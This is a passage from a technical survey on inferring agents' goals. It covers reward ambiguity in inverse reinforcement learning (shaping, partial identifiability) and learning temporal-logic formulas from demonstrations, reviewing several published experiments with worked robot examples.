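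Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so only the potential of the starting state remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so all its options gain or lose the same amount and the best one stays the best. This argument applies to each run separately, so it holds for any transition probabilities.

Take a chain of three states, s0, s1 and the goal. Moving from s0 to s1 earns 0, and moving from s1 to the goal earns 10 and ends the run. The agent may also wait in s0 or s1 for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9. If Φ(s1) is changed to −20 and the other potentials stay at 0, the first move earns 0 + 0.9 × (−20) − 0 = −18, and the second earns 10 + 0.9 × 0 − (−20) = 30. The return from s0 is 9 both before the change (0 + 0.9 × 10) and after it (−18 + 0.9 × 30).

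| Step | Original reward | Shaped with Φ(s1) = −20 | Shaped with Φ(s0) = 9 and Φ(s1) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait in s0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| s0 to s1 | 0 | −18 | 0 |
| wait in s1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| s1 to the goal | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| *best return from s0* | 9 | 9 | 0 |

In the first shaped version, the correct first step looks punished. Someone reading the column would wrongly expect the agent to stay in s0, where waiting carries no penalty, or in s1, where it collects 2 per step. Staying in s1 for ever is worth 20, for example, whereas leaving at once is worth 30.

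Shaping can also make the right action easier to read from a table. The last column uses the best return available from each state as its potential, so every correct step earns 0 and every mistake earns a negative reward. But the reader can no longer tell from these rewards that the task is to reach the goal.

The sign of a reward can also mislead. If runs never end, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to every reward at this discount factor, so a designer can turn small penalties into bonuses without affecting behaviour. If runs can end, adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour earns the most. For example, adding 3 to every step of the wet robot's original reward makes each step earn +2. Wandering for ever then returns 20, while the direct route to the charger returns about 14.

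Shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can change how easily an agent learns it. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) look for a simpler equivalent reward before displaying one. They warn that a training algorithm may reach different policies under two rewards that are equivalent in theory. In the chain, an agent that has not yet found the goal has seen only the −18.

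### What different data leave open

IRL has all these ambiguities. Researchers call the reward only partially identifiable because several candidates would still fit even unlimited data. The extreme case is the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour. To exclude it, Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so an action the demonstrator never takes must be worse.

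Skalse and colleagues also identify an ambiguity that arises when an action has several possible outcomes. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 5 and 5, or of 100 and −90. They call a change that preserves these averages S′-redistribution (S′ is the next state), shortened here to "redistribution".

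Their main results list what each kind of data leaves undetermined, assuming an unlimited supply:

| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including scaling, shaping and redistribution |
| Behaviour in which costlier mistakes are rarer, in a known way | Shaping and redistribution |
| The numerical return of each complete run | Shaping that gives starting states a potential of 0, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
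| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs, down to single steps | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scaling and rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments any change that keeps the rewards in the same order and the zeros at zero |

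Oddly, a judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. In the usual model of a noisy judge, the chance of preferring one fragment over another depends on the difference between their returns. If someone compares a single step with doing nothing and prefers the step with probability $p$, its reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where β measures how reliable the judge is. With β equal to 1, a preference of 73% means a reward of about 1, and 88% means about 2. A perfect judge would prefer both steps every time, and nobody could tell which was worth more. The sizes matter when outcomes are uncertain. A certain 2 beats an even chance of 3 or nothing, but not an even chance of 30 or nothing, although 30 and 3 stand in the same order relative to 2 and 0.

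In theory, then, comparing fragments would distinguish the original chain from its shaped versions, provided people judge a fragment only by the reward it contains. Jenner and Gleave point out that people give credit for partial progress, so their comparisons may already reflect a shaped reward. Recovering the sizes exactly also depends on the judge making mistakes in just the way the model assumes.

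Combining two kinds of data narrows the set of possible rewards if each rules out candidates that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data from a single environment leave much the same ambiguity, so they expect data from several environments to narrow the set further. For the agent that learned to reach red doors, one demonstration in a maze with a blue door and a red chair would rule out more rewards than a thousand demonstrations in the original mazes.

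### When the leftover ambiguity matters

If the environment and the discount factor stay the same, much of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when the demonstrator makes worse mistakes less often, in the way the algorithm assumes, the inferred reward ranks every policy correctly. A reward inferred from optimal behaviour has the right optimal policies, but except in trivially small environments it may rank the others wrongly, which matters when comparing two imperfect robots.

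The guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. Suppose an icy path takes the robot to the charger half the time and into a ditch the other half, and the run ends either way. The true reward is 10 for the charger and −10 for the ditch, an average of 0. Rewards of −10 for the charger and 10 for the ditch also average 0, so no demonstration on this path can distinguish the two reward functions. If someone then grits the path and the robot reaches the charger 90% of the time, the path is worth 8 under the true reward and −8 under the other.

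A much smaller change is enough. Rewards of −1,000 for the charger and 1,000 for the ditch also fit the original behaviour, but if the chance of getting through rises from 50% to 51%, the path's value under them is −20. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the probabilities have changed, we can choose a reward that fits the old behaviour and gives the action any average value we like. Skalse and Abate add that after any change in the probabilities, however slight, the candidate rewards include some that are as far apart as their measure of distance allows.

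Shaping leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged when the transition probabilities change, but a change of discount factor can alter it. In the chain shaped with Φ(s1) = −20, going to the goal is worth −18 + 0.5 × 30 = −3 with a discount factor of 0.5, so the agent never leaves s0. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting in s1 forever is worth 40 and leaving for the goal is worth 30, so the agent moves to s1 and stays there. Under the original reward, the agent goes straight to the goal with either discount factor.

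These theorems concern the worst candidate that fits the data, and an algorithm biased toward simple rewards may never choose anything as strange as a bonus for ditches. But that protection comes from the algorithm's bias, not from the data. Another remedy is to let the reward depend only on the state and the action, which eliminates redistribution and restricts shaping. However, the right reward may not have that form. In the care-robot experiment by Kasenberg and colleagues, a similar restriction excluded every reward that could express the norm.

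All this also assumes that the algorithm has the right model of how a reward leads to behaviour. Skalse and Abate find that an algorithm using the noisy model can misjudge how noisy the demonstrator is and still infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly, but any other error in the model removes that guarantee. If the algorithm assumes perfect optimality, any error in the model removes it. Behaviour alone cannot show which model is right, because an agent that maximises a reward acts exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward.

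### One run and four formulas

A robot carries a parcel to a door. Let *p* mean that it is carrying the parcel and *q* that it is at the door. An observer sees one run of two steps: {p}, then {p, q}. The robot carries the parcel, and then it is at the door still carrying it. This trace satisfies all of the following:

- G p: the robot always carries the parcel.
- F q: it is at the door at some point.
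- X q: it is at the door at the next step.
- p U q: it carries the parcel until it is at the door.

The formulas disagree as soon as the robot does anything else:

| New run | G p | F q | X q | p U q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p}; {p, q}; {q} (puts the parcel down at the door) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| {p}; {}; {q} (drops it on the way) | no | yes | no | no |
| {p}; {p}; {p, q} (takes longer) | yes | yes | no | yes |
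| {p}; {p}; {p} (never arrives) | yes | no | no | no |

Many more formulas fit the observed run. With two propositions there are 16 possible runs of exactly two steps, and 32,768 different sets of such runs include the observed one. LTL has a formula for each of these sets. The least restrictive is *true*, which accepts every run and is as uninformative as a reward of 0 everywhere. The most restrictive spells out the observed run and accepts no other run of that length.

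More good runs won't necessarily settle the formula, because they can never rule out one that is too permissive. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1967 result by Gold that no method can be sure of eventually identifying the exact formula from positive examples alone, for a class of models that includes LTL over finite traces.

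### Choosing among the formulas

Negative examples, runs that the formula must reject, are the most direct way to choose between the formulas. Labelling the run that never arrives as bad rules out G p, and labelling the run with the dropped parcel as bad rules out F q. Both X q and p U q remain.

When more than one formula fits the examples, most algorithms prefer the shorter one. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, look for a formula of size 1 that fits, then size 2, and so on, where size is the number of distinct subformulas. With the original run as the only good example and those two bad ones, the search stops at X q, which has size 2. The observer would then conclude that the robot must reach the door in one step, although the time it takes may not matter. Labelling the slower delivery as good rules out X q, and p U q becomes the shortest formula that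 fits. Four well-chosen runs were enough, but they were easy to choose only because the table had already listed the alternatives.

The learner needs some limit on formula length. Neider and Roy (2025) explain in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that without one, it can list the differences between the good and bad runs, producing a long formula that doesn't help classify new runs. But preferring the shortest formula assumes that the true rule is short in the chosen notation. Roy, Fisman and Neider (2020) point out in *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language* that LTL cannot in general express that an event happens at every n-th step, which is easy to state in the language they use instead. Adding a proposition such as "delivered" would also change which formula is shortest.

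Learning from negative examples requires someone to collect them and label them correctly. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues note that in medicine or driving, collecting them could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. Neider and Roy describe methods for noisy data that minimise the share of misclassified examples instead of requiring a perfect fit. Such a method may also discard a correct label for a rare but important exception.

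A run may be labelled negative because people reject it or because the system never produces it. A formula learned from the first kind of negative run describes what people accept, while one learned from the second describes what the system does. Someone debugging a robot that charges while wet needs to distinguish the two, because the robot does produce the runs that people reject.

Kasenberg and Scheutz compare demonstrations with random behaviour, so their method needs no bad examples. A formula that holds in the demonstrations but rarely in random runs probably reflects something the demonstrator was doing on purpose. Suppose that in random runs each proposition is true half the time at each step, independently. Over two steps, G p then holds in 25% of random runs, X q in 50%, p U q in 62.5% and F q in 75%, so of these four formulas, the observed run most strongly supports G p. The result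 also depends on the environment. If the parcel is strapped to the robot, G p holds in every random run, so the same demonstration provides no evidence for G p and most strongly supports X q.

This method requires a model of the environment to generate the random runs. It also has trouble detecting rules that random behaviour rarely breaks. For example, if a robot moving at random rarely reaches the lava, a demonstrator who deliberately avoids lava looks much like one who ignores it.

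Roy, Gaglione and colleagues learn a formula without a model or bad examples. They set a maximum size and look for a most specific formula, meaning that no other formula within that limit fits the examples and accepts strictly fewer runs. Several formulas may qualify, and the algorithm returns one. The method assumes that unseen behaviour is probably forbidden, so it suits a thorough set of demonstrations but not a small one.

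Their test used 12 common LTL patterns, with 10,000 good runs for each and a formula size limit of ten. One algorithm returned a formula at least as specific as the true one in 5 cases, and the other did so in 3. In the remaining cases, the learned formula accepted some run that the true one rejects, an omission that is hard to notice by reading the formula. The test was harsh in some respects, because two of the patterns exceeded the size limit and each algorithm had 1,000 seconds.

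In another test, on simulated flights of an unmanned aircraft, one learned formula meant that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. The formula is short and readable, but it may describe how the aircraft turns more than what its controller was meant to achieve.

### Different wording, same meaning

Formulas can also be written differently but accept exactly the same runs, as with ¬F lava ("it is not the case that the robot ever touches lava") and G ¬lava ("the robot always avoids lava"). Another formula from the aircraft data, (F glide) → (G glide), means that if the aircraft ever glides, it always glides. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues paraphrase it as "either the UAV always glides, or it never glides", which is equivalent and much easier to understand.

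A program can test whether two formulas are equivalent by translating each one into an automaton and searching for a run that one accepts and the other rejects. If such a run exists, the program can display it; otherwise the formulas mean the same thing. The automaton can be enormous in the worst case, and in their faster algorithm Roy, Gaglione and colleagues gave up the guarantee by searching only for runs of up to eight steps. For formulas with a few short clauses, the full test is usually practical.

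Given two complete reward tables and a discount factor, a computer can also check whether shaping turns one into the other by solving linear equations for Φ. This is feasible for a small grid, but not for a neural network that assigns rewards to camera images.

### Which ambiguity is worse for debugging

Ambiguity is a worse problem for someone reading a reward than for someone reading a formula. Two rewards can favour the same behaviour everywhere and still give the same step opposite signs, and a reader can't tell this from either table alone. This is a problem even for the designer who wrote the reward and doesn't need to infer it. Calculating returns avoids the problem, but it requires more than reading the reward. Equivalent formulas can also be confusing, but they are equivalent in every environment and involve no discount factor.

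An inferred reward ranks every policy correctly if there are plenty of noisy demonstrations, the model of the noise is correct and the environment has not changed. A formula inferred from good runs alone has no comparable guarantee and may be missing a clause. In a changed environment, neither reliably predicts what the system will do unless the learner's assumptions happen to be right.

Disagreements between two candidate formulas are easier to find than disagreements between two candidate rewards. A program can take two formulas and produce a specific run on which they disagree, such as one where the robot puts the parcel down at the door. The designer can then say whether that run is acceptable, or set up the situation and watch what the robot does. With two rewards, somebody first has to choose a new environment and work out the best policy under each. Formulas lose this advantage if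 their propositions leave out the fact that matters, as when they cover only parcels and doors but the designer needs to distinguish a robot that knocks from one that doesn't.

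## Experiments that infer formulas from demonstrations

Many formulas fit any set of demonstrations, so an algorithm that infers one needs a way to score candidates and a way to search for the best. Researchers have mostly tested these algorithms on small tasks for which they wrote the correct formula themselves, so that they could check whether the algorithm recovered it.

### Violation cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz score a run by its violation cost, the smallest discounted number of steps that one would have to skip to make the run satisfy the formula:

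$$\mathrm{Viol}_\phi(\tau) = \min_{N:\ \tau\setminus N\ \models\ \phi}\ \sum_{t\in N}\gamma^t$$

Here $\tau$ is an infinite run, $N$ is a set of steps to skip, and $\tau\setminus N \models \phi$ means that the rest of the run satisfies $\phi$. Suppose $\phi$ is G p and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If p fails only at step 2, counting from 0, the cost is 0.9² = 0.81. If p also fails at step 5, the cost rises to about 1.40. If p never holds, the cost is 10, the maximum for this discount factor.

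The algorithm scores a candidate formula in four steps:

1. It turns the formula into an automaton that reads the run. At each step the automaton can either read the new state or skip it, and skipping costs 1, discounted.
2. It calculates the expected cost for an agent that chooses its actions at random.
3. It finds the cheapest set of steps to skip in each demonstration. Demonstrations are finite, so it assumes that the demonstrator acts at random after the recording ends.
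4. It subtracts the random agent's cost from the demonstrator's. A lower result is better.

Suppose a random agent makes p true half the time, so its expected cost for G p is 5. A demonstration of ten states in which p fails only at step 2 has a cost of 0.81, plus about 1.74 for the random behaviour assumed afterwards. The score for G p is therefore 2.55 − 5 = −2.45. The formula *true* has zero cost for both the demonstration and the random agent, so it scores 0. G p is the better fit because its score is lower.

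This version of the score uses only the states the demonstrator reached. Kasenberg and Scheutz also tried a version based on the demonstrator's actions. It builds a policy that chooses at random among the actions the demonstrator took in each situation, then calculates that policy's expected violation cost.

The search also minimizes the number of symbols in the formula. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of 100 formulas and recombines and mutates them for 50 generations. It returns the formulas that no other formula beats on both fit and length. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran it 20 times on each task with each score, and considered only formulas that begin with G.

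### The formulas it found

In the SlimChance task, the agent is in either a good state or a bad one. Trying leads to the good state 1% of the time, and not trying always leads to the bad one. The demonstrator's goal was G good, meaning "always be in the good state". In three demonstrations of ten steps each, the demonstrator tried at every step and reached the good state once.

With the state-based score, G good turned up in only 2 of the 20 searches. The other 18 settled on G false, which no run can satisfy but which had the same score as G good to seven decimal places. With the action-based score, G good turned up in all 20 searches, though some longer formulas fitted better. One of these, G(good ∨ X good), which requires the good state now or at the next step, scored −0.94, better than the −0.46 for G good, the correct formula. G good stayed on the list because it is shorter, and the designer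 has to decide how much fit to give up for brevity.

The second task, CleaningWorld, has a vacuum robot with a limited battery. The intended formula was G((X vacuum) U roomClean), roughly "at every point, keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The environment is deterministic, so the three demonstrations were identical. The robot vacuumed and recharged twice, and one unit of dirt was still left when the recording ended.

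All 20 searches with each score returned G roomClean ("the room is always clean") and G(F roomClean) ("the room is clean again and again"). None returned the intended formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the returned formulas may describe the robot better than the intended one, since they are simpler and produce the same behaviour. This is reasonable, but a designer would be wrong to read G roomClean as a rule that the robot obeys, because it is false at every step of the recording. The method infers formulas that the demonstrator violates less than a random agent would.

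Three of the action-based searches also returned G(F(roomClean ∨ dock)). A robot can satisfy this formula by docking and undocking forever without cleaning anything, yet the formula scored very slightly better than G(F roomClean). Someone inspecting the formula might suspect the robot of a fault it doesn't have.

The searches were slow. On SlimChance, which has two states, the search took about 3 minutes with the state-based score and about 6 with the action-based one. On CleaningWorld, which has 77 states, it took over 5 hours with the state-based score and about 9 with the action-based one. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that a reward function could express the goal in both tasks, and that IRL might easily recover it and would probably be faster. The experiment shows that the method can work, but doesn't show any advantage over rewards.

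### Comparing success with chance

The score that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use needs only two numbers for each formula: the share $q$ of demonstrations that satisfy it, and the probability $r$ that an agent acting at random would satisfy it. They derive the score from the principle of maximum entropy, which here means assuming as little as possible about the demonstrator beyond how often it succeeds. With $n$ demonstrations, the probability of a formula is approximately proportional to

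$$e^{\,nD}, \qquad D = q\ln\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r}$$

if $q$ is at least $r$, and is 0 otherwise. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the demonstrator's success rate departs from chance. Without the condition that $q$ must be at least $r$, a formula and its negation would always score the same.

Suppose the wet robot gives ten demonstrations, one of which is faulty because the robot brushes the lava and then charges while still wet. The probabilities given below for random behaviour are invented.

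| Candidate | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Chance under random actions | $nD$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| charge eventually | 10 | 50% | 6.9 |
| never touch lava | 9 | 40% | 5.5 |
| touch lava at some point | 1 | 60% | excluded |
| charge eventually, and never while wet | 9 | 20% | 11.5 |
| all three requirements | 9 | 10% | 17.6 |

All ten demonstrations satisfy "charge eventually", but the formula with all three requirements scores far higher despite the failed run. It is about 450 times as probable as the version without the lava requirement ($e^{17.6-11.5} \approx 450$). So the method can tolerate an occasional bad demonstration without anyone labeling it.

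The same calculation favors overfitted formulas. A formula that accepts the nine successful runs and almost nothing else, so that a random agent satisfies it once in a million attempts, would score about 121, higher than every candidate in the table. The score is therefore useful only with a restricted pool of candidates or with prior probabilities that count against such formulas. A follow-up paper, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019), describes good priors as essential for avoiding overfitting but leaves open how to choose them.

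Calculating $r$ is the slow part of the search, so the algorithm avoids it where possible. It orders the candidate formulas by implication and works from strictest to loosest. It skips a looser formula that accepts no more demonstrations than a stricter one that implies it, because the looser formula cannot score higher.

In the gridworld test, the robot already had the rule "recharge and avoid lava". The experimenters supplied five demonstrations that also respected the rule about drying, and the algorithm looked for the missing requirement among 930 candidates built from four tile colours. It took about 95 seconds, calculated $r$ for 172 of the candidates, and returned:

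$$H\big((yellow \wedge P\,blue) \rightarrow (\neg blue\ S\ brown)\big)$$

H, P and S are past-time operators meaning "at every step so far", "at some step so far" and "since". Yellow tiles are chargers, blue tiles are water and brown tiles are dryers. The formula means that whenever the robot is on a charger and has ever been in water, it has not been in water since it last stood on a dryer, which is the intended rule. The pool also contained wrong formulas, such as one requiring the robot to be wet before entering lava, so the algorithm could have chosen incorrectly. But this was one task with one set of demonstrations, and the experimenters had made sure that the pool contained the right formula.

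### Combining what has been learned

The robot in this test had to combine a new rule with one it already had. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that specifications are safer than rewards for this. A specification scores every run 1 or 0, so two scores A and B can be combined logically. Their minimum means "both", so an agent can earn a 1 only by completing both tasks. Their maximum means "either", and the larger of 1 − A and B means "if A, then B".

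There is no comparable rule for combining rewards. Suppose one algorithm learns the original reward for the wet robot, +10 for charging and −1 per step, and another learns a reward of −1 for charging wet. If the designer adds them, charging wet on the direct route earns 6 − 1 = 5 and drying first earns 3, so the robot charges wet. Multiplying the second reward by 10 wouldn't change the behavior of an agent that had only that reward, but in the sum it lowers the return for charging wet to −4, so the robot dries off first. Because an inferred reward has no natural scale, the designer can't tell from the demonstrations which sum is right. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues add that some newer methods combine rewards in a principled way, but guarantee only that the result is close to optimal for each reward, and a nearly optimal agent may still enter the lava.

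The argument holds for formulas joined by "and", with two qualifications. First, the combined formula may be impossible to satisfy, as on the map without a dryer, although Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues could confirm that the robot had a way to satisfy both rules in the gridworld. Second, the combined formula keeps any mistakes in its parts, so an inferred rule that is too strict will still forbid good runs in every larger task that includes it.

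### Demonstrations spoiled by chance

In environments with chance events, the maximum-entropy score models the demonstrator's choices as if they could depend on accidents that haven't happened yet. As a result, it predicts too few slips and doesn't predict that the demonstrator will correct its course after one.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia showed the effect with a single demonstration, in which a robot tried to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, slipped, and failed. The old score made the robot's actual task the least likely of the three specifications they compared, and less likely than the specification *true*, which would mean the robot had no goal. Their corrected score made the actual task more than three times as likely as any alternative.

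The correction models an agent that knows only the history so far, $h$. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the task:

$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[V(h')], \qquad V(h) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(h,a)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid h) = e^{Q(h,a)-V(h)}$$

At the end of a run, $V$ is $\theta$ if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The algorithm adjusts $\theta$ until the modelled agent succeeds as often as the demonstrators did. For example, if one action remains and $\theta$ = 2, option A, which is certain to succeed, has a value of 2, and option B, which succeeds half the time, has a value of 1. The agent then chooses A about 73% of the time, so a demonstration of option B is mild evidence against the formula, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

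A naive version of this calculation has to go through every possible history. With four actions, two outcomes for each and ten steps, there are over a billion. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia instead use a binary decision diagram, a graph that merges histories whose differences no longer matter. Its size grows linearly rather than exponentially with the number of steps. In their test, the largest diagram had 1,913 nodes, and none took more than 2 seconds to build.

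That test returned to the water and lava, with a 1 in 32 chance at each step of slipping to the left. Five of the six demonstrations succeeded. In the sixth the robot kept slipping and could not dry off within the ten steps allowed. No labels told the algorithm which one had failed. The scores are natural logarithms of how likely each specification makes the demonstrations, compared with *true*:

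| Specification | Score |
|---|---|
| true | 0 |
| avoid lava | −22 |
| eventually recharge | 5 |
| don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| all three | 27 |

The true task scores 12 higher than the runner-up, which means it makes the demonstrations about 160,000 times as likely. Tested alone, "avoid lava" and "don't recharge while wet" each score below *true*, so an algorithm that tested clauses one at a time would have rejected two of the three correct ones. A designer therefore can't add up the evidence for each clause to get the evidence for the whole formula, even though the formula divides into clauses. The experimenters compared only these eight specifications, and they describe how to choose candidates as an unsolved problem.

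### Setting a table and judging air combat

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, restrict the search with a template. Every candidate is a set of clauses joined by "and", and each clause takes one of three forms:

- G a: condition a always holds.
- needed(i) → F done(i): if subtask i is needed, the agent eventually completes it.
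- needed(i) → (¬done(j) U done(i)): if subtask i is needed, the agent doesn't complete j before i.

Bayesian inference multiplies each candidate formula's prior probability by how well the formula explains the data. The prior includes each possible clause of the first two kinds with probability 0.8 and generates the ordering clauses randomly. Shah and colleagues tried three ways of ordering the subtasks: a single chain covering every subtask, several separate chains, and a set of branching trees.

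Each time a demonstration satisfies a whole formula, the main likelihood function doubles the formula's weight once for each clause. A three-clause formula therefore gains a factor of 2 over a two-clause formula with each demonstration that satisfies both, or a factor of 1,024 after ten. One violation cancels the support of four satisfying demonstrations. The experiments also tested a likelihood that ignores the number of clauses, which tended to favor simple, uninformative formulas that every demonstration satisfied. A sampling algorithm then draws 10,000 formulas in proportion to their posterior probability, which gives a ranked list instead of a single answer.

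Six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table while a motion-capture system tracked eight pieces and the demonstrators' wrists. The true specification was to keep clear of a centrepiece, place whichever pieces the meal required, and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. Even with the template and the separate-chains prior, there are about 200 million candidate formulas for this task.

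With the separate-chains prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the branching-trees prior and all 71 demonstrations, the top formula included an extra rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon. Nobody had intended this rule, though people happened to place the fork first in all but four demonstrations.

The scoring should have ruled this formula out, because four violations lower its score far more than one extra clause can raise it across the other 67 demonstrations. Perhaps the same four demonstrations also violated the true specification, or perhaps the sampler did not find the better formula.

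Shah and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the number of clauses that the inferred and true formulas share by the number that appear in either. They report similarity above 90%. The true table-setting formula has 12 clauses, counting the implied rule that the large plate precedes the bowl. Adding the rule about the fork gives 12/13, or 92%, so a formula can score above 90% and still contain an unwanted rule. Shah and colleagues regard such extra orderings as restrictive but harmless, since a robot that follows them still sets the table correctly. However, the extra rule is wrong for someone reading the formula to find out what matters in the task.

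Their other test used 24 simulated air-combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each exercise met three objectives, and the algorithm learned from both successes and failures. On exercises held out from training, its best F1 scores were 0.674, 0.712 and 0.877. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Recurrent neural networks, used for comparison, scored 0.533, 0.533 and 0.481 because they learned to predict the most common outcome every time.

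The formulas here also contained clauses that were true of successful demonstrations but weren't part of the objective. For the objective of losing no more than 25% of friendly aircraft, the inferred formula also required shooting down 75% of the enemy fighters and releasing weapons at the target, so it would count a cautious mission with no losses as a failure. Shah and colleagues noticed the unnecessary clauses by reading the formula. This is an example of the benefit that advocates of formulas describe, although these readers had built the system and knew the stated objective.

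### Demonstrators who succeed but waste effort

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) detects overly permissive formulas without collecting any bad examples, by assuming that demonstrators try to minimize some quantity, such as path length. Each demonstration must complete the task, and its value for that quantity must be at most $1+\delta$ times the lowest possible. The algorithm proposes the smallest formula that fits the demonstrations, and a planner then looks for a run that satisfies this formula with a value below the demonstrator's divided by $1+\delta$. If one exists, the formula must be missing a requirement that kept the demonstrator from taking that run. The run becomes a negative example and the search continues.

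The wet robot example shows how this can expose an omission. The robot takes the 7-step route past the dryer, and the algorithm proposes G(¬lava) ∧ F(charge). With $\delta$ = 0.2, the algorithm rejects the formula if the planner finds a run that satisfies it in fewer than 7/1.2 ≈ 5.8 steps. The planner finds the 4-step route, so the formula is rejected. This result depends on $\delta$. If the designer allows for a demonstrator who takes 75% more steps than necessary, or a higher percentage, the detour could be plain inefficiency and the algorithm keeps the formula.

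The demonstrations also have to include cases where the requirement forces a less efficient choice. Chou and colleagues give the example of a robot that must visit one region before another. If the shortest path visits them in that order anyway, the demonstration looks the same as one with no rule about order. Inferring the rule requires another demonstration, in which obeying it makes the path longer.

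Unlike the other methods, this one also learns where each proposition holds, such as the size of the region around a cup. Chou and colleagues prove that it returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists, provided that the planner always finds a more efficient run when there is one. They applied it to a seven-joint robot arm and a quadrotor, and report that it did better than earlier methods that learn only from good examples. For complex systems like these, they used a faster planner that may miss more efficient runs, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

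### Starting from the formula

*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses formulas to infer rewards from demonstrations. The designer writes the STL formulas, divides them into hard and soft requirements, and states which ones take priority. The algorithm measures each demonstration's robustness on every formula and sums the results, giving more weight to higher-priority formulas. It spreads the reward from a good demonstration along its path and assigns the reward from a bad one only to the states where the violation occurred. It then adds these rewards together, weighting better demonstrations more heavily, and trains an agent on the total.

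Formulas in this design are easy to inspect because people wrote them, but the agent still learns from a table of numbers, and the conversion can introduce faults. With one hard requirement and one soft requirement below it, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. A demonstration that misses the hard requirement by 1 and exceeds the soft one by 4 gets −0.73 + 1.08 = 0.35. Because the total is positive, the algorithm would reward the state in which the violation occurred. Puranic and colleagues suggest squeezing each robustness value into a fixed range, which makes the total negative in this case. They report better results than a standard IRL method, but they only tested whether the trained agents satisfy the formulas and did not prove it.

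### How far formula search reaches

The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length. The wet robot's formula has 14 symbols and uses four propositions. Four propositions and the eight operators used so far (¬, ∧, ∨, →, G, F, X and U) can form 9,216 formulas of 5 symbols, about 880 million of 10 symbols and about 11 trillion of 14. Many of these are equivalent, but the genetic search that Kasenberg and Scheutz used examines only about 5,000 formulas per run. They expected it to find simple formulas that fit fairly well and to miss complex ones that fit better.

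Exhaustive search has the same limit. Shah and colleagues compared their method with TempLogIn, which examines every formula of one length before moving on to the next length. With three clauses, TempLogIn took 33 minutes and captured none of the task's orderings or goals. With five or ten clauses, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

None of the experiments in this table measured whether a designer given the inferred formula found a fault sooner.

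| Work | What the algorithm searched | Demonstrations | Time | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | Formulas beginning with G; those it reported have 2 to 5 symbols | 3 | 3 minutes to 9 hours | How often each formula appeared in 20 searches |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | 930 formulas over four colours | 5 | 95 seconds | Whether the intended rule came first |
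| Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia | 8 specifications | 6, one of them failed | Up to 2 seconds to build each diagram | How likely each specification made the demonstrations |
| Shah and colleagues, navigation tasks | Sets of template clauses for five threats and four or five places to visit | 5 to 50 | 10 to 90 minutes | Share of clauses in common with the true formula |

The faster methods require someone to narrow the search in advance, which can hide the fault a designer is looking for. Shah and colleagues use a template whose ordering clause applies only once, from the start of the run. It can express "dry off before charging" for a robot that starts wet, but a robot that dries off, falls into the water again and then charges still satisfies the clause. The rule that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues recovered forbids this, because it depends on what has happened since the robot was last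 on a dryer. To forbid it within the template, a designer would have to supply a proposition such as "not charging while wet", and would therefore need to have already thought of the problem.

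## Experiments that describe the goals of trained systems

A trained neural network has no known correct answer to check a description of its goals against, unlike the tasks in the demonstration experiments. But researchers can put the network in any situation, run it as often as they like and record its internal activity. They have used this access to turn networks into small automata, to search for formulas that match what a network does, and to fit utility functions to the choices of language models.

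### From a network's memory to a state machine

A recurrent neural network carries a memory from step to step as a long list of numbers. The memory lets a game-playing agent act on things that are no longer on the screen, but the numbers come without labels. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert such a network into a Moore machine, an automaton in which every state has one action attached and each observation moves the machine to its next state. The method has five steps:

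1. Run the trained network and record its memory, along with the features it extracts from each image.
2. Train two small networks, one for the memory and one for the features, to compress these numbers into a short code and rebuild them from it. Every entry in the code is −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both into the original network so that everything has to pass through the codes. If performance drops, retrain the combined network to reproduce the original's action probabilities.
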